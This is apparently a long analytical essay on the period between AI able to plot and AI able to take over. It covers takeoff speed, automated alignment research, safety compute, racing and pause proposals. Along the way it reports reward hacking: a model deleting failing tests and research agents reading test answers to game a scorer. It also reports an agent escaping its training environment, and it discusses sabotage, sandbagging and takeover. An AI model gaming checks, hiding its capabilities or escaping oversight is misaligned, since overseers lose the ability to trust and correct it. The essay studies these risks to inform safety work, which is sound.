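People need time to learn, and the time between two thresholds of AI ability depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose an AI starts plotting at one level and becomes able to win after a further 100-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, people have two years to learn. If it grows 1,000-fold a year, they have eight months. If it grows 100,000-fold a year, they have less than five months. That last rate is the lower end of Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year after AI research is fully automated.

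If it takes three months to find a problem, retrain a model and check the result, people could complete eight attempts in the slowest of these cases, two in the middle one and one in the fastest. AI labour might shorten each attempt, but some steps are hard to rush, such as testing whether a model stays honest over months of work.

The length of the window is therefore only a rough guide to how much people could learn in it. A three-year window might have two years between the thresholds or, if progress accelerates, two uneventful years followed by a rapid rise through both. Shlegeris stressed that he was discussing gradual progress, as the story of the dragon supposes, and his reply is strong under that assumption. Yudkowsky doubts that AI development will be so convenient. He asked whether Shlegeris really expected AI to improve itself, overtake every individual, overtake humanity as a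 whole and become able to seize power in that order, with a comfortable interval after each step and only one thing going wrong at a time.

### Why a long window might teach people less than they hope

Models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour less informative. One commenter compares this to a satellite whose test mode and launch mode run on substantially different software. Engineers are allowed to use only test mode on the ground, so they could fix every fault they found and still have little idea what would happen after launch. The comparison fits an AI that is plotting, but the two modes might be almost the same for one that isn't, so how much the tests reveal depends on whether AI systems plot.

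Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at AISI, worries that lessons from today's models could fail for stronger ones even without deliberate deception. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he said he expects a "phase shift" once models surpass humans, and noted that none of today's data comes from beyond that point. He gave the example of Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it on some poetry, its answers remained inoffensive, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. The team could see the poems and change the training, but people might not have that chance after a serious enough alignment failure in a superintelligence.

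Irving is less pessimistic than MIRI. He thinks the companies' plans could work. These plans combine training a model's character, having AI systems help supervise each other, and watching closely for bad behaviour. But he objects that nobody has a strong argument that this will be enough.

A commenter who had worked on MIRI's essay raised another problem, which is that the hopes for the window may succeed or fail together. These hopes include better tools for understanding AI, safety research done by AI, and a pause just before superintelligence. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as AI systems that aren't plotting, it could be as low as 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since a pause doesn't depend on honest AI in the way that AI-run research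 does.

The same commenter thought that people who want to make the most of the window are too confident about what it will look like. Estimates of its length vary a lot. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from human-level AI to AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year. He gives a 25% chance that it will take under two years and a 25% chance that it will take over fifty.

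Such uncertainty also counts against confident pessimism. If nobody knows how long people will have, what the systems will be like or whether they will plot, it is hard to see how the chance of disaster could be reliably above 90%. The philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk of takeover somewhere between 1% and 40%, makes this argument in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. MIRI's defenders say that present safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asks how they can be so sure it will still be insufficient once people have help from near-human AI and whatever extra time they can gain. One reply asked in return why anyone should be confident that it will be sufficient, and neither side has answered the other's question.

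Part of the disagreement is about whether people would use the window well. Shlegeris understood Yudkowsky to believe that humanity would fail even with ten years to work on the problem with human-level AI. Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky would still bet on failure but would think the odds noticeably better, and that his main doubt was whether researchers would do the necessary work. On that reading, people could learn enough in a long window but would fail to do so.

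### What evidence would favour either side

In 2025 researchers described some strange effects in language models. In one, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly in unrelated ways. Shlegeris said he would change his mind if each tenfold increase in effective compute brought surprises like this, and researchers could not find them in weaker models even when they went back to look. He would then expect more surprises at the next increase. But he thinks people could have discovered most of the known ones much earlier.

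Yudkowsky considers it irrelevant whether a problem could have been noticed, because people die from any problem they fail to notice in time. Looking back at weaker models shows whether AI changes in ways that nobody could foresee, while the record of what developers actually foresaw shows how alert they are. MIRI's case would be strongest if AI had changed in unforeseeable ways and developers had also missed problems they could have foreseen.

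According to a comment on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, if a company has fixed three problems in a row only after they occurred, we should expect it to miss the fourth as well. We have more reason to hope that a company will prevent a fatal problem if it regularly prevents other problems.

Reward hacking, in which a model games the measure it is scored on instead of doing the task, gives some support to each side. Yudkowsky pointed to a Claude model that deleted tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris replied that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this for years, so it was not an example of greater ability bringing a surprise. Another commenter added that better methods had since made it less common, even as models improved. The problem was foreseeable and at least partly fixable, as Shlegeris would expect, but developers foresaw it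 and still let it happen, as Yudkowsky would expect.

Developers could collect more direct evidence by finalising a safety method on one model, applying it unchanged to a model with ten times the effective compute, and counting the failures. Repeated successes would favour Shlegeris's view, especially if the developers had predicted the results, while repeated failures would favour MIRI's, even if the developers could fix each one. No such experiment can include a real opportunity to take over, so success would reduce but not eliminate the uncertainty about whether the method would work on a model that had one.

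Catching a weak AI in a genuine plot would be bad news about AI systems but fairly good news about the window, since it would suggest that AIs start plotting before they become powerful and that people can still detect it. Finding no plots would be reassuring only if the same methods reliably caught models that researchers had secretly trained to plot, and kept doing so as those models got better at hiding it.

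## How much safety work fits into the window?

With AI labour, people could do far more safety research in a year of the window than they could alone, but some of that research would take as long as it does now. Experiments that build on each other have to run in order, and people can check only so much work in a week. Two windows of the same length could therefore produce very different amounts of useful research.

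### Work that more researchers can't speed up

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new training method keeps an AI system honest over long tasks. In this invented example, they must run three two-month experiments, and they need the results of each to design the next. The project also takes 60 person-years of work that they can divide among themselves, such as writing code and reading the system's outputs.

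| Researchers | Time for the work they can divide | Time for the three experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 years | 6 months | 6.5 years |
| 100 | 7 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 22 days | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| 100,000 | 5 hours | 6 months | 6 months |

Increasing the workforce from 10 researchers to 1,000 saves almost six years, but a further increase to 100,000 saves only about three weeks. However large the workforce, a 12-month window has room for at most two such chains of experiments in a row, and an 18-month window for three. With enough chips, a company could run thousands of chains in parallel on different questions and learn much more in total, but it could act on what it had learned and try again only once or twice.

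Researchers could finish the chain sooner by running follow-up experiments before they know the earlier results. If each of the first two experiments had ten possible results, they could run every possible follow-up at the same time and have the answer in two months. That would take 111 experiments (1 + 10 + 100) instead of three, so they would need 37 times the computing power. They would also have to foresee all ten results each time. If they got a surprising result, which is often the most useful kind, they would have to go back to running the experiments in order.

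Human judgement sets another limit. If 20 experts can each check one AI-written paper a week, they can check about 1,000 a year, whether AI writes 2,000 papers or 2 million. They could have other AI systems do the checking, but they would then need a reason to trust those systems.

### The trillion person-years

In the 2023 talk that proposed a window of one or two years, Buck Shlegeris supposed that solving the problems of that period would take about a trillion person-years of labour. He put the world's workforce at six billion people, so finishing in one year would take about 167 times that many. He mistakenly gives the figure as 12 times, which would supply only 72 billion person-years. Later in the talk he imagines having only three months, which would require about 667 times the world's workforce.

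Shlegeris gives no calculation for the trillion person-years. He uses the figure to describe a dilemma in which people summon "unreliable eldritch spirits" to do their work and hope to finish before the spirits organise a coup. A workforce so much larger than humanity seems able to seize power by numbers alone. But people have advantages, because they decide how the AI systems are organised, train them on faked coup opportunities and can reward them for reporting each other. The argument works just as well with a billion, so the figure is best read as "an enormous amount".

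Taken literally, it means that a company with the equivalent of a million researchers, as in Greenblatt's example, would need a million years. Even the 500 billion AI workers that the GATE model predicts 15 years into takeoff would need two years.

Besides research, the work that Shlegeris has in mind includes having AI systems review other AI systems' plans for anything suspicious and repair security flaws in everybody's software. The amount of reviewing grows with the use of AI. If there were ten billion AI workers and people wanted one reviewer for every ten, reviewing alone would take a billion person-years each year. Many copies of a model can easily share such work, so AI labour should help with it a great deal.

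A total in person-years doesn't show the difference between this kind of work and research. A trillion AI systems working for one year supply as much labour as a thousand people working for a billion years, but the AI systems only have time for two six-month chains of experiments, one after the other.

### Useful but not yet too dangerous

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a contest between two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the second, people safely use AI to make stronger systems safe, to judge how dangerous they are and to hold back development when necessary. If AI does most of the work in the first loop while slow and scarce human researchers do most of it in the second, Carlsmith expects disaster unless people restrain development a great deal.

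The best time to use AI for safety would be the "sweet spot" when it is useful enough to help but can't yet disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives three reasons people might get little from this period. AI may become able to take over before it becomes useful enough, so there is no sweet spot. AI may improve so quickly that the sweet spot ends almost at once; if it lasted four months, not even one of the six-month chains would fit. Or people may have enough time but fail to get good safety work out of the systems.

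The sweet spot may also come at different times for different tasks. AI might be able to help governments negotiate before it is good enough for alignment research. Better computer security and monitoring could make the sweet spot last longer by stopping systems that could otherwise take over.

The next stage, which Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", roughly matches the window. In this stage, AI systems could disempower humanity, and people depend on them not wanting to. People could still use AI for safety work, but they would already need to have made enough progress in shaping what AI systems want. The danger is greater if a few systems could easily disempower humanity than if millions would have to cooperate to do it.

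One commenter on the essay complained that its categories describe how researchers talk about AI more than how future AI will behave. Carlsmith accepted that this was a risk. The commenter also pointed out that the strongest AI a company could run safely if it did everything right is very different from the strongest it would run safely in practice. This second objection seems more important to me, because it means there is no single sweet spot. A careful company might be in the sweet spot while a careless one with an equally capable model had already passed it.

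### Research that people find hard to judge

Automating alignment research may be the most important use of AI labour. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets the goal of building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. It should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and it could then do much of the remaining research at high speed. People could still supervise it and step in when they found a problem.

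How well this works depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three cases:

- In the easiest, a researcher tries to improve a number, such as a test score. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this.
- In ordinary science, people ask whether an experiment is sound and whether a theory fits the data. They have a good record of answering such questions, and much of alignment research is of this kind.
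- In conceptual research, they can't run a decisive experiment or check a proof, and have to judge an argument by thinking about it. Philosophy and predictions about the far future are examples, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on them.

AI can help people judge its work, for instance by pointing out errors, but nobody knows how much this can help. Carlsmith doubts that such help would enable average online gig workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

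Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first. AI could run huge numbers of experiments on how to check AI's work, how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones and how to detect plotting. People would then use the results to automate the conceptual research. This order makes sense, but the second step has to wait for the first. If the methods for checking take most of the window to develop, little time is left for the work they were meant to check.

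A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that capability research is easier to automate than alignment research, because a company can judge it by revenue and can recover from a failure and try again, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith takes some comfort that poor evaluation would also slow the automation of other work, including some capability research, which gives companies good commercial reasons to improve evaluation. But those improvements might come too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

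If the AI systems are plotting, they could also sabotage their safety work, or hold back their best ideas while appearing to try their hardest. Careful checking might catch the sabotage, but it wouldn't reveal the ideas they held back.

Serious mistakes are possible even if the AIs aren't plotting. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises a plan in which AI agents gather evidence that each new generation of agents is safe and gradually take over more of the research. People would hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperformed them at every relevant task. The paper argues that this could lead to convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, because alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers might then unintentionally release a misaligned system.

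Extra labour doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. If a hundred reviewers each have an 80% chance of judging a paper correctly and make errors independently, the majority will almost certainly be right. If all hundred are copies of one model and share the same blind spots, the majority could be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

### What happened when AI agents did the research

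*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents worked on a real alignment problem, how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

The score is the share of the performance gap between teacher and student that a training method recovers. If the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

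Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took part, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Each had its own workspace, a forum shared with the others and access to a server that scored its results. Anthropic gave each a deliberately vague starting direction, and the agents chose their own hypotheses, designed experiments and analysed the results. Two human researchers had reached a score of 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. In the example above, those scores would mean that about 65% and 79% of answers were correct.

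Up to Speed's *Import AI 454* reports that the agents worked for a combined 800 hours at about $22 an hour, so the work cost roughly $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents therefore benefited from much more labour as well as any advantage in skill. This hardly matters to anyone short of time, because the agents got a much better result in fewer days.

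Some of the agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, so the model learned nothing from its teacher. Another found that it could run code against the tests and read off the answers. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* reports that Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

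The successful methods also failed on production models, the ones that a company offers to users. This is a serious weakness, since a safety method is of little use if it works only on the models it was developed on. Still, the experiment shows that AI can already do a good deal of research where there is a score to improve. Wen and colleagues conclude only that automating "this kind of research" is practical. The cheating and the failure on production models suggest that people will have trouble automating even this kind, and conceptual research has no score to improve.

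### How much computing power safety research gets

AI labour runs on chips, so the amount of safety work also depends on how many chips a company gives to it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan assumes that a company going at full speed gives safety research 5% of its computing power. If it takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, that is equivalent to using all of the company's computing power for safety research for about 27 days.

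The share of AI companies' computing that goes to safety is uncertain. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety during one week of 2026. The share of its total computing would be smaller, because the total also includes serving customers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety over four years.

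More chips bring limited gains in Gan's model. Half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% therefore makes learning only about 20% faster, and quadrupling it makes learning 50% faster, whereas doubling the number of months doubles the total learned. Adding researchers differs from adding time in a similar way, but we are assuming that safety research follows this pattern, and nobody has measured whether it does.

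Gan considers a case in which the company takes the extra chips from its customers, who give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the climb. The company can then devote a steady share of nearly 15% of its computing power to safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If it instead does more of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of its computing power and returning to 5% halfway through the climb in capability, the chance falls to 51%.

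Early work is worth more in this model because it makes everything that follows less dangerous, and because the company has fewer chips then, so customers lose less. Waiting for stronger AI researchers might make sense if they speed up safety research enough. Gan finds that safety's share should rise relative to the customers' share only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive during the climb. AI labour might well achieve that on problems with a clear score, but conceptual research might not speed up nearly as much.

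If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, a 5% share for safety research doubles to 1.8 months of the whole company's work. The computation available for that research rises ninefold, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, growing eightfold over 18 months and 64-fold over 36. Safety research gets the equivalent of about three months of the whole company's initial computing power over the shorter climb and 27 months over the longer one.

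| | 18-month climb | 36-month climb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's 5%, in months of the whole company | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| The same, measured in the company's starting chips | 3 | 27 |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Chance with extra safety work early, paid for by customers | 51% | 25% |

Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75% for both climbs, so the last row shows only that extra safety work achieves more over a longer climb, where the faster learning has twice as many months to build up. Compared with a 5% share, a steady 15% share leaves the remaining hazard about 43% lower by the end of an 18-month climb and about 66% lower by the end of a 36-month climb.

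In these figures, learning depends on the share of chips that safety gets, so growth in the total number of chips has no effect. Gan also tries a version in which the half of learning that uses chips rises with the square root of the company's total computing power. The chance of catastrophe at full speed over 18 months then falls from 75% to 59%. How much a large increase in AI labour would help therefore depends heavily on how learning scales with computing power, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

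### What to do before the window opens

Shlegeris argued in 2022 that the speed of takeoff changes what safety researchers should do beforehand. If takeoff is fast, the danger of takeover will never look much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research. Their job is then to solve technical problems, as in any other field. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems will show many of the same problems first, and companies will assign many people to them. Researchers who started early should then look for the problems that companies will neglect. Shlegeris had come to believe that companies would use simple versions of several proposed safety methods anyway, such as having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems.

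One critic replied that companies would fix the problems customers could see and end up training their systems to hide the rest, so even a slow takeoff would not make the danger obvious. Shlegeris expected people to notice more than that, as many had noticed that Facebook's news feed was designed to get clicks. If the critic is right, hidden problems are worth working on in advance whether takeoff is fast or slow.

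Another reply was that research takes calendar time as well as labour. If safety research takes a year longer than the takeoff, it will fail even if the takeoff is slow. Other people also have to accept the results. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics, and every developer with a supercomputer would have to understand and apply the methods that prevent a takeover.

A short window therefore makes it more important to do the slow, sequential work beforehand and save for later the work that many AI systems can do in parallel. Experiments that run for months are obvious candidates to do early, and so is developing methods for checking AI's research.

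Researchers could also build test cases for safety methods. In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris recommended deliberately creating AI systems that misbehave in ways as close as possible to those people fear. Researchers could then judge a safety method by whether it fixes the misbehaviour. For problems that people can now only argue about, such test cases could also give AI agents a score to improve, as in Anthropic's experiment.

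To work out which timelines people should prepare for, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares how much good a given effort would do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. It concludes that work against takeover probably achieves most if automation is two to ten years away. It recommends that people who can do the work themselves concentrate on the near end of that range and donors on the far end.

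If time is short, skilled people are scarce, so each of them matters more. Money matters less, because new projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower as well, which would give donors more time to hire as many roughly human-level, still controllable AI researchers as they could pay for. Kokotajlo argues that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, which would weaken the case for waiting. Some experiments would also have to run one after another, however many AI researchers there were.

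Forethought also estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a very early takeoff is more likely to leave a few people with most of the power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought calls the analysis rough, and this part depends on broad judgements about politics.

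The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, advises against planning for any single date. His median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. But he thinks there is a one-in-five chance it will arrive either within three years or more than a hundred years from now. He recommends preparing more for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because people are least ready for them, while still pursuing some projects that take five or ten years.

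Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance that such AI arrives within five years at about 20%, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Starting a research field or training new researchers can take as long, and can return many times the effort put in. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

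The essay predates the November 2026 forecasts, which moved the expected dates much closer. Someone who now puts the chance of such AI within five years at 60% would count a five-year project at only 40% of its value, so the project would have to be at least 2.5 times as good as the best quick alternative. A five-year project can finish in time if it starts when a ten-year window opens, but with a one-year window it has to start at least four years before the window opens.

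## Can the window be made longer on purpose?

Developers could lengthen the window by agreeing to improve AI more slowly, but a company or country that slows down alone gains much less and may lose its lead. Most forecasts of the window's length leave this choice out. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect automated AI researchers in 2027 only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

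Shlegeris said he would feel substantially safer if companies automated research over a decade instead of in one year of explosive growth. How much safer depends partly on where the extra nine years fall. Companies could spend nine years with AI too weak to take over and then go through the whole window in the tenth, or the window could open early and last most of the decade.

### Delaying the start or stretching the rest

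If companies delay the start of the window, no state hazard builds up in the meantime, because no system in use can take over. People keep learning from the weaker systems, but this lowers the transition hazard of later steps only if the lessons still hold for stronger AI. If companies stretch the window instead, people can study the systems they are worried about, with help from more capable AI labour, but they also face the state hazard for longer.

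The earlier worked example had a 12-month window and a transition hazard of 1.0 that halved with every 12 months of safety work. Suppose people can add one year, either before the window or inside it.

| Where the extra year goes | Chance of takeover, state hazard 0.02 a month | Chance of takeover, state hazard 0.005 a month |
|---|---|---|
| No extra year | 52% | 43% |
| Inside the window | 52% | 31% |
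| Before it, with safety work as productive as inside | 39% | 27% |
| Before it, with safety work half as productive | 45% | 34% |
| Before it, with useless safety work | 52% | 43% |

At the higher state hazard, stretching the window has almost no effect on takeover risk, because the added exposure cancels the benefit of the added knowledge. At the lower state hazard, stretching the window is better than delaying it unless early safety work is at least about 70% as productive as work inside the window. Gan prefers early pauses and the AI Futures Project prefers late ones, and both preferences depend on much the same judgement about how productive early safety work is compared with later work.

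The table assumes that a delay has no effect on how fast AI improves once the window opens, which may be wrong.

### The argument for an early start

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, mainly because a delay could make the takeoff faster. If companies stop training stronger models while factories go on making chips, unused computing power builds up, which researchers call a compute overhang, and whoever resumes training can advance very quickly.

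New competitors may also appear during a delay. A few companies can reach an agreement more easily than dozens can, especially if they are in rival countries. Supporters of an early start also argue that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems during takeoff and governments tend to regulate dangers they can see.

Gan's model gives an idea of the size of the overhang. In the model, a company that pauses for 12 months at the Automated Coder and then goes at full speed reaches TED-AI 11.2 months after the pause ends, compared with 18 months if it never pauses. After a 24-month pause, it takes 6.5 months. The one-year pause therefore postpones TED-AI by about five months, and the two-year pause by about a year.

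An early pause still lowers the risk in this model, but if rapid progress is dangerous in itself, the overhang is a greater concern than Gan's results suggest.

But a pause doesn't have to leave a pile of idle chips. Advanced chips depend on a fragile chain of suppliers in several countries, so governments might find it easier to slow chip production than software development. Hurrying also certainly shortens the time before the window, while the slower takeoff it is meant to bring may never come. No company can simply choose a slow takeoff if the technology allows a fast one. The argument for hurrying is convenient for companies that already want to move fast, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to check it carefully.

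By late 2026 the same reasoning supported slowing down. If time is most valuable during takeoff, and AI has begun to speed up AI research, then developers should try to gain time now. OpenAI had already asked whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to AI that can improve itself.

### Why companies race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks why companies would go so fast if a catastrophe would ruin them too. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research into stronger AI. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5. The companies also prefer to be paid sooner, so each month of waiting costs them 0.25% of the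 value at the end.

In Gan's full-speed climb, which takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a one-month delay by the whole industry would lower the total hazard by 0.083. If one company delays alone, the hazard falls by only a third as much, about 0.028. That company loses about 2.5% of its expected value because it is less likely to win the prize, plus the 0.25% for waiting. These losses roughly cancel the benefit of the lower hazard, so the company has no reason to slow down.

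A rule that binds all three companies leaves each one's odds of winning unchanged. The only loss they still count is the 0.25% for each month of waiting, so they do best to keep slowing down until another month would lower the hazard by less than 0.0025. The climb then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule would. If one company cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the rule would bring.

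Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord commits the companies to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies in the model would respond by raising the share used for research on stronger AI to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

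Open publication could also end the race in principle. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and published findings would also reach rivals abroad.

Because Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would spend half of their computing power on research, the model does not show that competition causes the present pace. In the model, competition has to be strong for companies to go that fast when the danger is so high. Without any reward for arriving first, they would take 55 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, companies would go at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a reward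 for arriving first.

### Why an agreement weakens over time

Countries face a similar problem, and time makes it worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a leading country and a follower six months behind. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so the follower slows down when the leader stops and there is less and less left to copy. In a simplified version where each country's own research has a constant speed, the follower catches up in

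*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that copied ideas close each month, and *u* is how much faster the follower advances by copying than by its own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 0.132 and *u* is 3.9, a six-month lead takes 12 months to disappear.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year. Gan calculates that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe in either country from 80% to 29%. If both countries paused, the chance would be 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36. For these figures, Gan assumes that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by stopping it. If both programmes run to completion, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after a 24-month joint pause.

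The joint pause becomes harder to maintain because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them looks unchanged.

Inspectors then have less time to catch a cheater. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0 and successful cheating is worth 3.2. A country that gets caught in time receives only 1.0, because the other side resumes too. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. To keep that chance at 32% as the catch-up time shrinks, the countries must monitor each other more and more. This costs each country about 0.86 at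 the start, 1.2 after a year and 1.8 after two. After 18.9 months, it costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains by keeping the agreement instead of racing.

| Change to the example | How long both countries would still pay for monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
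| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a longer pause, in which the United States and China would stop advancing AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. A five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or some other way to protect the leader's response time. The growing stock of chips shortens that time, so limiting new chips seems the most direct remedy. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given and does not examine such a limit.

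Gan chose the values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2 without evidence, and they strongly affect the dates. They imply that governments see a race as much less dangerous than it is in the rest of the model. If governments believed the risk was 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than race, so its threat to resume would not be credible. The agreement would then work only between about month 6 and month 10. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee compliance, and a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success.

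### The proposals of late 2026

People at the leading AI companies began asking for ways to slow down before anyone had agreed how to do it. In June, Anthropic became the first of these companies to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees at leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

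*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of AI progress. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

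Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its restricted training environment.

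Limits of this kind tie each step in capability to safety knowledge instead of a date, so they would lengthen the window only where safety research fell behind. They might also take effect soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A limit seven years away on the old trend would be about one year away on the new one.

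Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity, though very useful in research, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It therefore leaves out what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code.

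In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports two problems that Anthropic sees in a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, which would accumulate as unused chips do during a pause and could make progress sudden once companies passed the limit.

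These objections count against using perplexity alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that it is the right measure for setting limits but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent speedup seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A limit on chips alone would not account for those efficiency gains.

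Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to stop sooner. They call for substantially slower development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and that using a misaligned one to improve AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. SAR plausibly marks the start of the window, so a pause before it would delay the window, while OpenAI's limits would mostly lengthen it. Christiano's estimate of a roughly 10% risk of takeover in the coming year is also a reason to slow down.

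### What slowing down would cost

A slower takeoff would delay the benefits of advanced AI, and some people would die who might have lived. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent a third of these deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 20 million more deaths, or about 0.25% of the world's population. If a takeover would kill everyone, a delay that lowered the chance of takeover by more than about 0.25 percentage points would, on average, save more lives than it lost.

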